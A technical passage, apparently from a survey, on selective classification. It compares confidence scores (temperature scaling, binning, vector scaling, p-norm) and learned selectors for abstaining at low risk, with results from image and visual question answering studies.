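| WideResNet-50 | Excess AURC | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
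| WideResNet-50 | ECE | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.030 |

Temperature scaling removed almost all of the small CNN's calibration error but lowered its excess AURC by only 0.001. Self-adaptive training left the CNN with an ECE of 0.116, far worse than after temperature scaling, but with a slightly smaller gap. Ensembles had the smallest gap for all three architectures. These results are good evidence that, at least for these networks, calibrating a network can leave its ranking largely unchanged.

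Excess AURC also varies widely between datasets. Rabanser and Papernot report 0.003 for WideResNet-50 with temperature scaling on CIFAR-10, about a tenth of its value on CIFAR-100. The small CNN with self-adaptive training had 0.166 on Stanford Cars, twice its value on CIFAR-100.

With more than two classes, temperature scaling can reorder answers, as in the earlier example of soup and cereal. Two inputs change places if their MSPs become equal at any temperature between the old one and the new one, and many pairs could meet that condition. Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps must be very rare because two inputs have equal MSPs only at isolated temperatures, but this doesn't follow, since the change in temperature can cross one of them. The table is better evidence than the argument, but it shows only that the swaps made little difference to the average over all coverages, and they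 could still have changed coverage at 1% risk.

Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gains from self-adaptive training and ensembles to better ranking. But of the three alternatives to the plain MSP, only temperature scaling keeps the classifier's answers the same. An ensemble can give different answers from any of its members, and self-adaptive training produces a different network, so both can change the accuracy and the hindsight part as well as the ranking loss. *Towards Better Selective Classification* similarly argues that methods that add a special output for abstaining owe their advantage to a classifier that generalises better.

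### Causes that interact

Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the sources of the gap interact, which they say makes attribution to a single source "challenging". For example, if a network learns the true class probabilities more accurately, its answers improve, and its MSP also tends to rank them better. One change then reduces both the capacity term and the ranking term.

Their own results show how large the problem is. Replacing the small CNN and its MSP with an ensemble of ResNet-18s lowers excess AURC on CIFAR-100 from 0.086 to 0.026, a reduction of 0.060. The credit for each change depends on which comes first:

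| Order of changes | Reduction from the larger network | Reduction from the ensemble | Ensemble's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble first, then larger network | 0.039 | 0.021 | 35% |
| Larger network first, then ensemble | 0.053 | 0.007 | 12% |

Both rows are correct, and the data give no reason to prefer one order over the other. Attributing 35% of the gap to ranking and the rest to capacity is therefore no better founded than attributing 12% to ranking. A team can still use figures like these to decide what to do next, as long as it measures each change from its current system. A team with a small CNN would gain more from a larger network than from an ensemble. A team that already runs ResNet-18 would gain 0.002 from moving to WideResNet-50 and 0.007 from an ensemble.

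The amount of label noise can also change. Rabanser and Papernot call it irreducible, yet recommend repeated labels to reduce it. Both claims can be right, depending on where the noise comes from. If annotators sometimes press the wrong key, a majority vote among five of them removes most of the mistakes. But if a photograph shows the back of a plain white box, five annotators can do no better than one, and only a different photograph would help.

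Measuring the two parts exactly requires η_h, which nobody knows for ordinary photographs. A lower bound on the ranking loss is easier to obtain. Suppose a new score raises the accuracy of a classifier's answers from 97% to 99% at the same coverage. Provided the answers themselves haven't changed, the hindsight part is the same for both scores, so the old score had a ranking loss of at least two points at that coverage, apart from sampling error.

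## Changing the confidence score without retraining

Retraining a network takes a lot of compute, and people who download a trained network often can't retrain it, but replacing the confidence score takes only a few lines of code. If the predictions stay the same, any extra coverage must come from ranking them better by confidence. Many replacement scores come from research on calibration, and some of them cannot improve the ranking.

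### Changes that keep the order

Suppose an operator replaces every score s with f(s), where f is strictly increasing. An answer passes the threshold θ under the old score exactly when it passes f(θ) under the new one. The operator can therefore accept the same sets of answers as before and no others, so the risk-coverage curve does not change. Xia and colleagues give the extreme example of raising every probability to the 1000th power, which turns a score of 0.99 into 0.00004. The new scores are useless as probabilities, but they rank the answers in the same order.

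This rule can also reveal a faulty evaluation. One version of DOCTOR, an error-detection method that Granese and colleagues published in 2021, uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP) and rejects an answer when 1 − MSP is greater than γ times the MSP. This is the same as accepting the answer when the MSP is at least 1/(1 + γ), so this version simply thresholds the MSP. The DOCTOR paper nevertheless reported different results for DOCTOR and the MSP. Cattelan and Silva suspect that its evaluation used too few thresholds.

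Some calibration methods, such as isotonic regression, never reverse the order of two answers but can give them equal scores. Isotonic regression goes through held-out answers in order of score and merges neighboring groups wherever the higher-scored group was right less often than the lower-scored one. Each answer's new score is the share of correct answers in its group. On the ten grocery photographs, the new scores are 1 for the top two answers, 0.75 for the next four, 0.67 for the next three and 0 for the last.

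Histogram binning replaces each score with the share of correct answers in its bin. With bins of width 0.2, the top six photographs get 0.83 and the other four get 0.5. Both methods reduce the expected calibration error (ECE) on these photographs from 0.093 to zero, but binning also reduces coverage:

| Score | Coverage at 1% risk | Coverage at 20% risk | Coverage at 25% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 60% | 90% |
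| Isotonic regression | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| Histogram binning | 0% | 60% | 60% |

Isotonic regression doesn't reduce coverage here, but it can in other cases. Suppose the top 100 answers are right and the next four are wrong, right, wrong and right. The original score allows 102 answers at 1% risk. Isotonic regression gives the last four the same value of 0.5, so the system must accept all of them or none. Accepting all four would exceed 1% risk, so it can give only 100 answers.

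Histogram binning destroys the order of the scores within each bin. Rabanser and Papernot advise against it for this reason, although they earlier state that both it and isotonic regression preserve the order and so leave the gap unchanged. Binning can also reverse the order between bins. With bins of width 0.1, the two grocery photographs that scored between 0.8 and 0.9 get a new score of 1, because both answers were right, while those above 0.9 get 0.75.

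An operator who needs calibrated probabilities can avoid these problems by keeping two confidence scores for each prediction. The operator shows the user the calibrated score and uses the original score to decide whether the classifier should answer.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all logits by a constant T, usually the value that minimises the cross-entropy loss on held-out examples. A temperature below 1 raises the maximum softmax probability (MSP) and a temperature above 1 lowers it, without changing the predicted class.

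With two classes, as shown earlier, this cannot change the order of the answers. With more classes, let d_j be the lead of the largest logit over that of rival class j. Then

MSP = 1 / (1 + the sum over all rivals of exp(−d_j/T)),

and the order can depend on T. Suppose that on input A the top class leads both rivals by 2, and on input B it leads one rival by 1.5 and the other by 10.

| Temperature | MSP for A | MSP for B |
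|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.787 | 0.818 |
| 0.72 | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| 0.5 | 0.965 | 0.953 |

B ranks first at a temperature of 1 because it has only one close rival, while A has two. Lowering the temperature shrinks the terms for distant rivals faster than the term for the nearest one, so at very low temperatures the order depends almost entirely on the lead over the runner-up. A has the larger lead there and ranks first. B ranks first again at very high temperatures, where the order depends on the average lead over all rivals.

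Published claims conflict on how temperature scaling affects selective classification. Whitehead and colleagues state that it cannot change the ranking of predictions by confidence. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, a study of 523 ImageNet classifiers, found that temperature scaling usually improved both AUROC and selective performance. Rabanser and Papernot found almost no effect on CIFAR-100.

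Whitehead and colleagues' statement is true only for two classes. The other two results are compatible because the effect depends on the network. Galil and colleagues found that most of the networks whose ranking improved had received a temperature below 1, and that those with a temperature above 1 tended to get worse. A temperature below 1 corrects underconfidence, and one above 1 corrects overconfidence. Rabanser and Papernot trained their baseline networks with plain cross-entropy, which tends to produce overconfidence, so a small effect on the ranking is unsurprising. They do not report the temperatures, so this explanation is untested.

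The result also depends on the purpose for which the temperature is chosen. Cattelan and Silva compared the usual choice with the temperature that gave the lowest area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) on held-out images. These are their averages for ImageNet classifiers:

| Score | ECE | Gain in normalised AURC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.131 | 0 |
| MSP, temperature chosen for cross-entropy | 0.030 | 0.037 |
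| MSP, temperature chosen for AURC | 0.104 | 0.058 |

The usual temperature removes most of the calibration error, but the other temperature improves the ranking more while leaving most of that error. The reported gains are slightly inflated because Cattelan and Silva count any loss, or any gain below 0.01, as zero. They justify this by noting that an operator can check each new score on held-out data and keep the MSP if that works better.

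Calibrating a network can therefore improve its choice of when to abstain, but only as a side effect of changing how its answers rank by confidence. An operator who cares about abstention should choose the temperature that improves it most.

### Vector scaling

Vector scaling gives each class k its own weight w_k and offset b_k and replaces the logit z_k with w_k z_k + b_k. The score can then depend on which class the network predicted. Suppose that among answers with an MSP of 0.9, "soup" is right 99% of the time and "detergent" only 80%. Lowering the offset for detergent ranks the detergent answers below the soup answers, even in a classifier with only two classes. A single temperature cannot do this, because it divides every logit by the same number.

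Vector scaling can also change the answers. If detergent has a logit of 4.2 and soup has 4, lowering the detergent logit by 1 changes the answer to soup. Accuracy and ideal coverage may then change too, so a gain in coverage does not prove that the ranking improved.

The evidence on vector scaling is mixed. Whitehead and colleagues found that it increased coverage in visual question answering. Rabanser and Papernot advise against it, citing a study by Le-Coz and others (2024) in which vector scaling, histogram binning and Dirichlet scaling (a more flexible relative of vector scaling) consistently lowered AUROC. They also cite Zhu and others (2022), who argue that calibration in general may make abstention worse.

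These findings do not directly contradict each other, because a lower AUROC does not necessarily mean lower coverage at 1% risk. The amount of held-out data may also matter. Rabanser and Papernot describe the harm found by Le-Coz and others as a problem with large numbers of classes. With a thousand classes, vector scaling has 2,000 constants to fit, and 5,000 held-out images would provide only five per class. The offset for detergent might then depend on a single unusual photograph. Overfitting of this kind is only a guess at the cause of the harm, but the possibility is a good reason to test vector scaling on labelled examples not used to fit it.

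### Dividing by the p-norm

Cattelan and Silva proposed a score that does not use the softmax. It subtracts the mean of the logits from each one and divides the largest result by the length of the whole vector. For K classes, with μ the mean of the logits,

score = (z_top − μ) / (|z₁ − μ|^p + … + |z_K − μ|^p)^(1/p).

When p is 2, the denominator is the ordinary length of the vector. A larger p gives more weight to the logits furthest from the mean. Adding a constant to every logit or multiplying them all by the same positive number does not change the score. The score can be computed from softmax values alone, because their logarithms differ from the logits only by a constant, which subtracting the mean removes.

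In the earlier example with 1,000 classes, the network gave soup a probability of 0.50 for one photograph and spread the rest evenly over the other 999 classes. For another it gave cereal 0.55 and detergent 0.44. With p = 5, the calculation is:

| | Soup photograph | Cereal photograph |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Top logit minus the mean | 6.90 | 10.89 |
| Second logit minus the mean | −0.01 | 10.67 |
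| Length of the vector (p = 5) | 6.90 | 12.39 |
| Score | 1.00 | 0.88 |

Unlike the MSP, the new score ranks soup first, because no single class comes near it.

A low temperature would also put soup first, but it has a side effect. Suppose three classes have logits of 10, 8 and 7, and the other 997 have logits of 0. Each rival of the top class lowers the score by an amount that depends on the rival's logit. The table compares the other rivals' terms with that of the runner-up, whose logit is 8.

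| Score | Third class, relative to the runner-up | Other 997 classes together, relative to the runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 37% | 33% |
| MSP with a temperature of 0.5 | 14% | 0.01% |
| p-norm with p = 5 | 51% | almost 0% |

Under the MSP, classes with no real chance of being right together count about as much as the third class. A temperature of 0.5 removes their influence but also most of the third class's. The p-norm removes their influence and still counts the third class. Cattelan and Silva observed something similar in EfficientNet-B3, a convolutional network. With the MSP, the classes ranked 100th or lower together counted twice as much as the second-ranked class. With the p-norm, their combined term was 2.4% of the second-ranked class's term.

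The method is useless for two-class problems. Subtracting the mean leaves the two logits equally far from zero, so every input gets the same score of 2^(−1/p). The operator has to use the MSP or another score instead.

### The study of 84 classifiers

Cattelan and Silva tested more than 20 tunable scores on 84 pretrained ImageNet classifiers. They tuned each score on 5,000 images, measured its performance on another 45,000, and repeated this for ten random splits. The table gives the normalised AURC for two of the classifiers, where 0 means a perfect ranking and 1 a random one.

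| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| MSP, temperature chosen for cross-entropy | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| MSP, temperature chosen for AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Largest logit | 0.768 | 0.338 |
| Lead of the largest logit over the second | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| Largest logit with p-norm | 0.169 | 0.202 |

For EfficientNet-V2-XL, the p-norm reduced the normalised AURC by about 62%. The difference between the two largest logits, which needs no tuning, achieved most of this reduction. For VGG16, no score was noticeably better than the MSP, and several were worse.

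Of the 84 networks in the collection, 58 (69%) gained considerably from a new score. The collection included every ImageNet classifier in one public library, plus others chosen mainly because Galil and colleagues had highlighted them, so this share is not an estimate for neural networks in general.

The p-norm gave the highest average gain, at 0.069. Setting each input's temperature according to the entropy of its softmax values gave 0.063. With only 500 tuning images, the p-norm's average gain was still 0.067, while the gain from a temperature chosen for AURC fell from 0.058 to 0.052. Fixing p at 5 or 6 for every network gave 0.068, so tuning p adds almost nothing. The ordinary length (p = 2) gave only 0.015. Even with a fixed p, the operator needs some labelled images to check whether the network does better with the MSP.

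Cattelan and Silva chose p by its effect on AURC, which averages risk over all coverages. An operator with a 1% risk limit could instead choose p by coverage at that limit, but the choice would depend on very few errors. A system that answers half of 5,000 tuning images at 1% risk makes only 25 mistakes.

### Why some networks gain nothing

Training with plain cross-entropy pushes the softmax values towards the true class probabilities, which would make the maximum softmax probability (MSP) the best possible score. Cattelan and Silva argue that a simple formula is then unlikely to give a better estimate. Many recent training recipes instead aim for the highest accuracy and use softened labels, which leave the network underconfident.

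Most of the networks that the p-norm improved were underconfident, although Cattelan and Silva had expected it to work by correcting overconfidence. They now attribute the gains to the reduced influence of unlikely classes.

Results from two versions of MNASNet, a small convolutional network, suggest that the cause lies in training rather than architecture. The versions share a design but differ in width. The narrower one had a normalised AURC of 0.183 with the MSP and gained nothing from a new score. The wider one had 0.327 with the MSP, and the p-norm lowered this to 0.183. The comparison would be stronger if the networks had the same width and differed only in training.

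In label-smoothing experiments by Xia and colleagues, normalising the logits after training largely removed the harm that smoothing had done. Their explanation is that normalisation lowers the score as the top logit grows, and so lowers the scores of errors that smoothing had left with unusually large top logits.

This is compatible with Cattelan and Silva's account. In the example above, soup and cereal have similar MSPs, but their top logits are 6.90 and 10.89 above the mean. The cereal logit must be larger because another class also has a high logit, while the other logits in the soup example are all low. At a given MSP, a large top logit therefore often means that another class has a close logit, and the p-norm lowers the score for either reason. Label smoothing is probably not the only cause, since Cattelan and Silva also suspect mixup, and many training recipes use both.

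### The gap that remains

With the p-norm, EfficientNet-V2-XL reached a 2% error rate while answering 55.3% of the images. It could not reach that rate at any coverage with the MSP. Its predictions did not change, so its ideal coverage at 2% risk is still 87.3%, and the coverage gap fell from 87.3 points to 32.0. At least 55.3 points of the original gap therefore came from the score, not from ambiguous images or wrong labels.

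The repair reverses the earlier comparison with the less accurate ViT-B/32-SAM. At 2% risk, the repaired EfficientNet-V2-XL answers 19 percentage points more of the images than ViT-B/32-SAM does with the MSP. Across their collection, Cattelan and Silva found that once each network had its best score, ranking the networks by AURC gave almost exactly the same order as ranking them by accuracy. A team choosing between downloaded classifiers should therefore repair the scores before comparing coverage.

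The repaired network's remaining gap of 32.0 points is still slightly larger than the 27.0 points of ViT-L/16-384 with the MSP. It is unclear how much of the remaining gap any score could close. After tuning, the best scores for EfficientNet-V2-XL had nearly the same normalised AURC, between 0.169 and 0.174, despite using different formulas. This suggests that little more can be gained from the logits with simple formulas. It is weak evidence about more complicated ones, because all the successful scores concentrate on the largest logits.

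The gains also carried over to photographs unlike the tuning images. Cattelan and Silva took a ResNet-50 with an accuracy of 80.8% and measured how many harder images it could classify while maintaining that accuracy. They kept the value of p chosen on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The ideal coverages below follow from the network's accuracy on each set.

| Test images | Accuracy | Coverage with MSP | Coverage with p-norm | Ideal coverage |
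|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 69.8% | 76.2% | 78.7% | 86.3% |
| Artificially corrupted, second of five levels | 58.9% | 52.3% | 58.6% | 72.9% |

On the corrupted images, the p-norm closed 6.3 points of a 20.6-point gap. These tests allow an error rate of about 19%, so they provide little evidence about coverage at 1% risk under distribution shift.

These scores are all computed from the logits, so they cannot separate a right answer from a wrong one with identical logits, even when the photographs look quite different. Separating them requires information from the photograph or from the network's earlier layers.

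## Training a second model to predict the errors

A selector is a second model trained to predict whether the classifier's answer is correct. It can use the classifier's internal representation of a photograph as well as its logits, so it can distinguish between answers with the same softmax score. According to *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* (Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues, 2023), Corbière and others trained such a confidence model on top of deep networks in 2019.

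Suppose a grocery classifier gives its answers on 1,000 photographs a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 0.95, and 950 of them are right. The classifier is right on 99% of the 500 sharp photographs but only 91% of the other 500, which have glare on the package. Because all 1,000 answers have the same MSP, a system that selects by MSP and must keep the risk among them at 1% can give none of them. A selector that detects the glare ranks the sharp photographs first, so the system can answer those 500 at a risk of 1%.

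To train a selector, developers run the classifier on labelled examples, record whether each answer was right, and fit the second model to these results. If the selector minimises squared error, its best prediction for inputs that it cannot tell apart is the share of them that the classifier gets right. A good selector therefore estimates the probability of a correct answer, and Franc and colleagues proved that ranking inputs by this probability is optimal. The selector can learn to recognise errors only if the classifier gets some of the training examples wrong.

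### Selectors for visual question answering

Whitehead and colleagues used VQA v2, a dataset of questions about photographs with ten human answers to each question. The training set has 443,757 questions. The researchers split the validation set into 86,138 questions for training selectors, 21,878 for tuning them and 106,338 for the final test, with no photograph in more than one part.

The experiments used four networks. Pythia won a 2018 competition in visual question answering. ViLBERT and VisualBERT are transformers with additional training on pictures and text. CLIP-ViL, the most accurate, combines the image encoder from CLIP with a design that won the 2020 competition.

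The selector is a small network added to the classifier, which stays unchanged. It receives the classifier's representations of the image and the question, its joint representation of the two, and its logits. It uses these to predict the credit the answer will earn, between 0 and 1. The table gives the coverage of CLIP-ViL, averaged over ten training runs.

| Score | 1% risk | 5% risk | 10% risk | 20% risk |
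|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 6.83% | 34.08% | 54.00% | 82.30% |
| MSP after vector scaling | 12.43% | 36.02% | 54.03% | 82.54% |
| Selector | 15.66% | 37.92% | 55.81% | 82.74% |
| Ideal, allowing for partial credit | 65.71% | 71.86% | 77.79% | 87.51% |

At 1% risk, the selector raises the number of test questions answered from about 7,300 to 16,700 and reduces the coverage gap from 58.9 points to 50.1. The answers do not change, so the whole gain comes from better ranking. At 20% risk, the three scores are within half a point of each other, because this limit allows most of the confident errors.

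Coverage at 1% risk also rose for the other networks, but by less, from 5.84% to 8.30% for Pythia, from 7.49% to 11.26% for ViLBERT and from 6.85% to 10.67% for VisualBERT.

Vector scaling, which uses only the logits, achieved almost two thirds of the selector's gain on CLIP-ViL. Better calibration does not seem to explain this gain, because vector scaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) more on Pythia, from 0.170 to 0.094, but added only 0.4 points of coverage at 1% risk. On CLIP-ViL it reduced the ECE from 0.197 to 0.152 and added 5.6 points.

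The selector needs 86,138 labelled questions, which could have gone into training the classifier instead. Whitehead and colleagues tried this with CLIP-ViL and measured the results on the tuning questions:

| Use of the extra questions | Accuracy | Coverage at 1% risk | Coverage at 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, MSP as the score | 69.70% | 3.32% | 81.21% |
| Training the classifier, MSP as the score | 70.52% | 6.57% | 83.25% |
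| Training a selector | 69.70% | 12.92% | 82.27% |

The questions are more useful for training the classifier if an operator can accept a 20% risk of error, but at 1% risk they are much more useful for training the selector.

Higher accuracy does not guarantee higher coverage. CLIP-ViL is 2.5 points more accurate than ViLBERT, but with the MSP it answers 6.83% of the questions at 1% risk, compared with 7.49% for ViLBERT. The 0.66-point difference is weak evidence by itself, since the researchers had only one trained copy of ViLBERT. With a selector, CLIP-ViL covers 4.4 points more than ViLBERT, an advantage that did not appear with the MSP.

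### What the selector needs to know

Whitehead and colleagues also trained selectors on parts of the available information. These results are for one copy of CLIP-ViL on the tuning questions.

| Selector's inputs | Target | Coverage at 1% risk | Coverage at 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Credit | 0.00% | 10.18% |
| Question | Credit | 0.02% | 76.33% |
| Logits | Credit | 5.08% | 81.98% |
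| Joint representation | Credit | 13.26% | 80.23% |
| All four | Credit | 12.92% | 82.27% |
| All four | Right or wrong | 6.51% | 81.58% |

A selector given only the question works fairly well at 20% risk, probably because some kinds of question are much easier than others. It is useless at 1% risk, where it has to detect the rare failures on easy kinds of question.

At 1% risk, a selector trained on the joint representation achieves more than twice the coverage of one trained on the logits. The classifier computes the logits from this representation, so they can't contain information that the representation lacks. But the logits give better coverage at 20% risk, so a selector evidently doesn't extract all the information in its inputs. The result for the logits probably also understates their value, because vector scaling used them to reach 12.43% coverage on the test set.

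The choice of target matters as much as the inputs. At 1% risk, a selector trained to predict only "right" or "wrong" had half the coverage of one trained to predict the credit an answer earns. If any credit counts as right, an answer that is sure to earn a credit of 0.3 ranks above one with a 95% chance of full credit and a 5% chance of none, even though the first has an expected loss of 0.7 and the second 0.05. Predicting the credit ranks them correctly.

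The selector's design mattered less. Reducing the selector to a single layer lowered coverage from 12.92% to 10.38%, while a four-layer transformer reached 13.25%. At 12.92% coverage, the system gives about 2,800 answers and the risk limit allows a total loss equal to 28 wrong ones, so the transformer's gain of 0.33 percentage points is too small to mean much.

Synonyms are one reason the selector can improve on the softmax. If the weather in a picture is fine, the classifier may split its probability among "sunny", "clear" and "nice". The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is then low even though each answer is acceptable, and a selector can learn to raise the score. With both thresholds set for a heavy penalty on errors, the classifier answered 2.4 times as many questions in the most difficult category with the selector as with the MSP, but only 1.1 times as many of those that need no picture.

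### Effective reliability

It is awkward to compare systems that differ in both risk and coverage. Whitehead and colleagues propose a single measure, effective reliability, for operators who can assign a penalty c to errors. An answer that earns some credit scores that credit, an answer that earns none scores −c, and an abstention scores 0. The effective reliability Φ_c is the average score over all questions.

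For the grocery classifier with ten photographs, the best threshold depends on the penalty c for a wrong answer. With c = 1, the best threshold is 0.58, which gives seven right and two wrong answers and a score of (7 − 2)/10 = 0.5. With c = 10, one error outweighs all seven correct answers, so the classifier does best by answering only the two photographs it is most confident about, for a score of 0.2. If it abstained on exactly its three errors, it would score 0.7, its accuracy, at any penalty.

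When every answer is simply right or wrong, an answer with probability p of being right is worth giving if p exceeds c(1 − p), that is, if p is greater than c/(1 + c). This is Chow's cost rule with a reward for correct answers. The required probability is 50% for a penalty of 1, 90.9% for 10 and 99.0% for 100. For CLIP-ViL, the scores in percent were:

| Method | c = 1 | c = 10 | c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
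| Answering everything | 47.7 | −153.3 | −2,162.8 |
| MSP | 54.8 | 21.9 | 2.8 |
| MSP after vector scaling | 55.0 | 23.2 | 5.3 |
| Selector | 55.5 | 25.9 | 8.0 |
| Perfect abstention | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |

At a penalty of 100, the selector answered 11.4% of the questions at a risk of 0.6%. The penalty is stricter than a 1% risk limit, under which the selector could answer 15.7%. A risk limit constrains only the average error across the answered questions, whereas under the penalty an answer is worth giving only if its expected gain exceeds its expected penalty.

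One weakness of the measure is that an answer matching only one of the ten human answers still earns partial credit, adding 0.3 to the score even at a penalty of 100. Geifman and El-Yaniv's objection to costs also applies, since an operator who cannot choose a sensible penalty cannot use the measure.

A penalty of 100 also makes the score sensitive to faulty labels. In the manual inspection described earlier, which was a check on this, about 93% of the answers marked wholly wrong really were wrong. For CLIP-ViL, the share was 95% with the MSP and 87% with the selector. The selector's lower share is expected, because as a selector removes more real errors, faulty labels account for more of the answers still marked wrong. The selector's figures imply about 47 answers marked wholly wrong, six of them unfairly. Treating these six as abstentions raised its score from 8.7 to 9.3, while the MSP's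 score rose from 1.3 to 1.7, so the selector kept its lead.

### Learning from the errors of other networks

If some questions are set aside to train the selector, the classifier cannot learn from them. Both models can be trained on the same questions, but the classifier makes fewer errors on questions it has already fitted than on new ones. CLIP-ViL was right on 87.4% of its training questions and 70.7% of the test questions, so errors would be less than half as common in the selector's training data as in use. The classifier's representations of memorised questions may also differ from those of new ones.

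Dancette and colleagues solved this problem with a method called Learning from Your Peers. They divide the training questions into ten parts and train ten networks, each on nine of the parts. Each network then answers the questions in the remaining part, and its results become the selector's labels. A final network trains on all ten parts, and the selector learns to predict the labels from this network's representations. Only the final network and the selector are needed after training.

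The researchers tested the method on CLIP-ViL and on two sizes of OFA, a pretrained transformer that generates its answer piece by piece. For OFA, they used the product of the pieces' probabilities instead of the MSP. The table gives coverage at 1% risk.

| Score | CLIP-ViL | OFA-Base | OFA-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 5.54% | 14.88% | 16.31% |
| Selector, set-aside questions | 15.79% | 23.78% | 30.86% |
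| Selector, classifier's own results on its training questions | 6.45% | 26.64% | 31.47% |
| Selector, Learning from Your Peers | 18.40% | 27.71% | 32.92% |

The classifiers in the second row trained on fewer questions and were slightly less accurate. Depending on the choice of labels, the selector for CLIP-ViL either barely improves on the MSP or more than triples the MSP's coverage. OFA-Base fitted its training questions less closely, with an accuracy of 82.9% on them and 75.2% on the test questions, so its own results were nearly as useful as those of its peers.

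Dancette and colleagues point out that coverage of 32.92% is about double the previous best of 15.79%. Most of this improvement comes from the network, since OFA-Large already reached 30.86% with a selector trained in the older way. Learning from Your Peers added about two points. The model's accuracy was 77.8%, so its ideal coverage is at most 78.6%. If partial credit lowers this by five points, as it did for CLIP-ViL, the gap between achieved and ideal coverage is about 41 points.

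The method takes a lot of compute because it requires ten extra training runs, but two may be enough. With two parts instead of ten, coverage for OFA-Base was 27.64%, almost the same as before. Training the selector at the same time as the classifier would take even less compute, but it reduced coverage to 16.04%.

The method also worked on a task without partial credit, in which OFA-Base had to decide whether a picture supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. Coverage at 1% risk was 12.04% with the MSP, 12.62% with a selector trained on the classifier's own results and 16.57% with Learning from Your Peers. The classifier was right 77.9% of the time, so the ideal coverage at that risk was 78.7%.

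### Variation between training runs

Coverage at 1% risk can differ considerably between networks with nearly the same accuracy. Dancette and colleagues used a copy of CLIP-ViL that Whitehead's group had released. With the MSP, this copy answered 4.97% of the test questions at 1% risk, while the average over ten copies was 6.83%. Its accuracy was 69.98%, and the average was 70.01%.

Two versions of OFA-Base differed even more. The one trained on fewer questions had an accuracy of 74.87% and a coverage of 3.45%, and the other had 75.18% and 14.88%. Some of this difference may come from the extra training questions. But OFA-Large's coverage, averaged over five runs, was lower with the same extra questions (16.31%) than without them (20.57%).

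Such swings are possible because the result depends on a small number of errors. At 3.45% coverage, a system gives about 3,700 answers, and it reaches the risk limit when its total loss equals 37 wrong answers. A few dozen more errors near the top of the ranking can therefore remove most of the coverage while changing accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

Selectors gave steadier results. Across the ten copies of CLIP-ViL, coverage with a selector averaged 15.66%, with a standard deviation of 0.71 points. A difference of one or two points between single runs is therefore still weak evidence that one method is better.

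### Unfamiliar questions

A selector learns from the errors in its training data and may miss other kinds of errors. Dancette and colleagues mixed the test questions with questions from AdVQA, which people wrote to make existing networks fail. The table shows coverage at 1% risk for OFA-Large.

| Share of AdVQA questions | MSP | Selector, set-aside questions | Learning from Your Peers |
|---|---|---|---|
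| 0% | 16.31% | 30.86% | 32.92% |
| 10% | 1.30% | 23.53% | 25.38% |
| 33% | 0.13% | 9.18% | 9.44% |
| 50% | 0.12% | 5.56% | 3.51% |
| 67% | 0.08% | 3.03% | 0.08% |

When 10% of the questions came from AdVQA, accuracy fell by only three points, but coverage with the MSP fell by more than 90%. Many of the new errors must have had a very high MSP. The selectors kept about three quarters of their coverage.

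In the last two rows, Learning from Your Peers did worse than the older method. The researchers suggest that the classifier may fit its training data too closely in such cases. These rows are also less reliable than the others. The last mixture has about 7,500 questions, so 3% coverage means about 230 answers, of which only two can be wrong.

Two attempts to prepare the selector for unfamiliar questions did not help. One gave it measures of how far an input lies from the training data. The other added questions from two other datasets to its training. With OFA-Base and 10% AdVQA questions, the second change lowered coverage from 19.00% to 18.48%.

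The selector handled VizWiz, a dataset of photographs taken and questions asked by blind people, more easily than AdVQA. When VizWiz made up half of the test, OFA-Base at 1% risk answered none of the questions with the MSP, 9.31% with the older selector and 11.81% with Learning from Your Peers. Dancette and colleagues attribute the better results to how different VizWiz looks from the training data. AdVQA uses the same kind of photographs as VQA v2, so its questions are harder to recognise as unusual.

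### When a second model can do better

A classifier's stated probabilities imply an estimate of its own loss. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, ask when a second model can improve on that estimate. Their main result is that, with two classes, a second model can improve on it only if the classifier is miscalibrated on some group of inputs that the second model can identify.

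The squared loss shows why. Let p be the stated probability of class 1, and let y be 1 if the input belongs to class 1 and 0 otherwise. Then

(y − p)² = p(1 − p) + (1 − 2p)(y − p).

The first term is the loss that the classifier expects if its probabilities are right. Let d be the second model's prediction minus this term. Compared with the classifier's own estimate, the second model reduces the mean squared error by

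2 × the mean of d(1 − 2p)(y − p) − the mean of d².

The reduction can be positive only if the first mean is positive. In that case, y is on average above p where d(1 − 2p) is positive, or below p where it is negative, so the second model identifies inputs on which the stated probabilities are systematically wrong. Conversely, if y − p is correlated with some function of the input, the second model can use a small multiple of that function to improve its prediction, unless p is one half.

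If the two classes are "soup" and "not soup", the stated probability of 0.95 implies an expected loss of 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475, on each of the 1,000 photographs in the earlier example. The actual average is 0.0115 on sharp photographs and 0.0835 on those with glare. A second model that detects glare can predict both averages, which imply that the correct probabilities are 0.99 for sharp photographs and 0.91 for those with glare. The classifier is calibrated over all 1,000 photographs but not within either group.

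A classifier is multicalibrated if it is calibrated within every group that a given family of models can identify, including groups that overlap. If no selector in the family can predict the losses better than the classifier does, the classifier is multicalibrated, except where its predictions are near one half. At p = 0.5 the squared loss is 0.25 whatever the label, so predicting it requires no knowledge of the input. In experiments with several kinds of classifier, Gollakota and colleagues found that second models improved more on the classifier's own loss predictions when the classifier was further from multicalibration, and more on groups with larger calibration errors.

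Better loss prediction does not always increase coverage. If a two-class classifier is equally overconfident on every kind of input, a second model can predict its losses better by lowering every stated confidence, but the order of the answers stays the same. Coverage improves only if the second model separates answers that the classifier ranks together or reorders answers that it ranks wrongly, as with the glare.

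The result also implies that a better classifier exists whenever a selector has an advantage. Gollakota and colleagues conclude that a selector should add little to a well-trained classifier. The theorem gives no method for training such a classifier, however. When Whitehead's group trained CLIP-ViL itself on the selector's questions, coverage at 1% risk rose to only about half of what the selector achieved. So far, a selector has been the more practical way to use this information.

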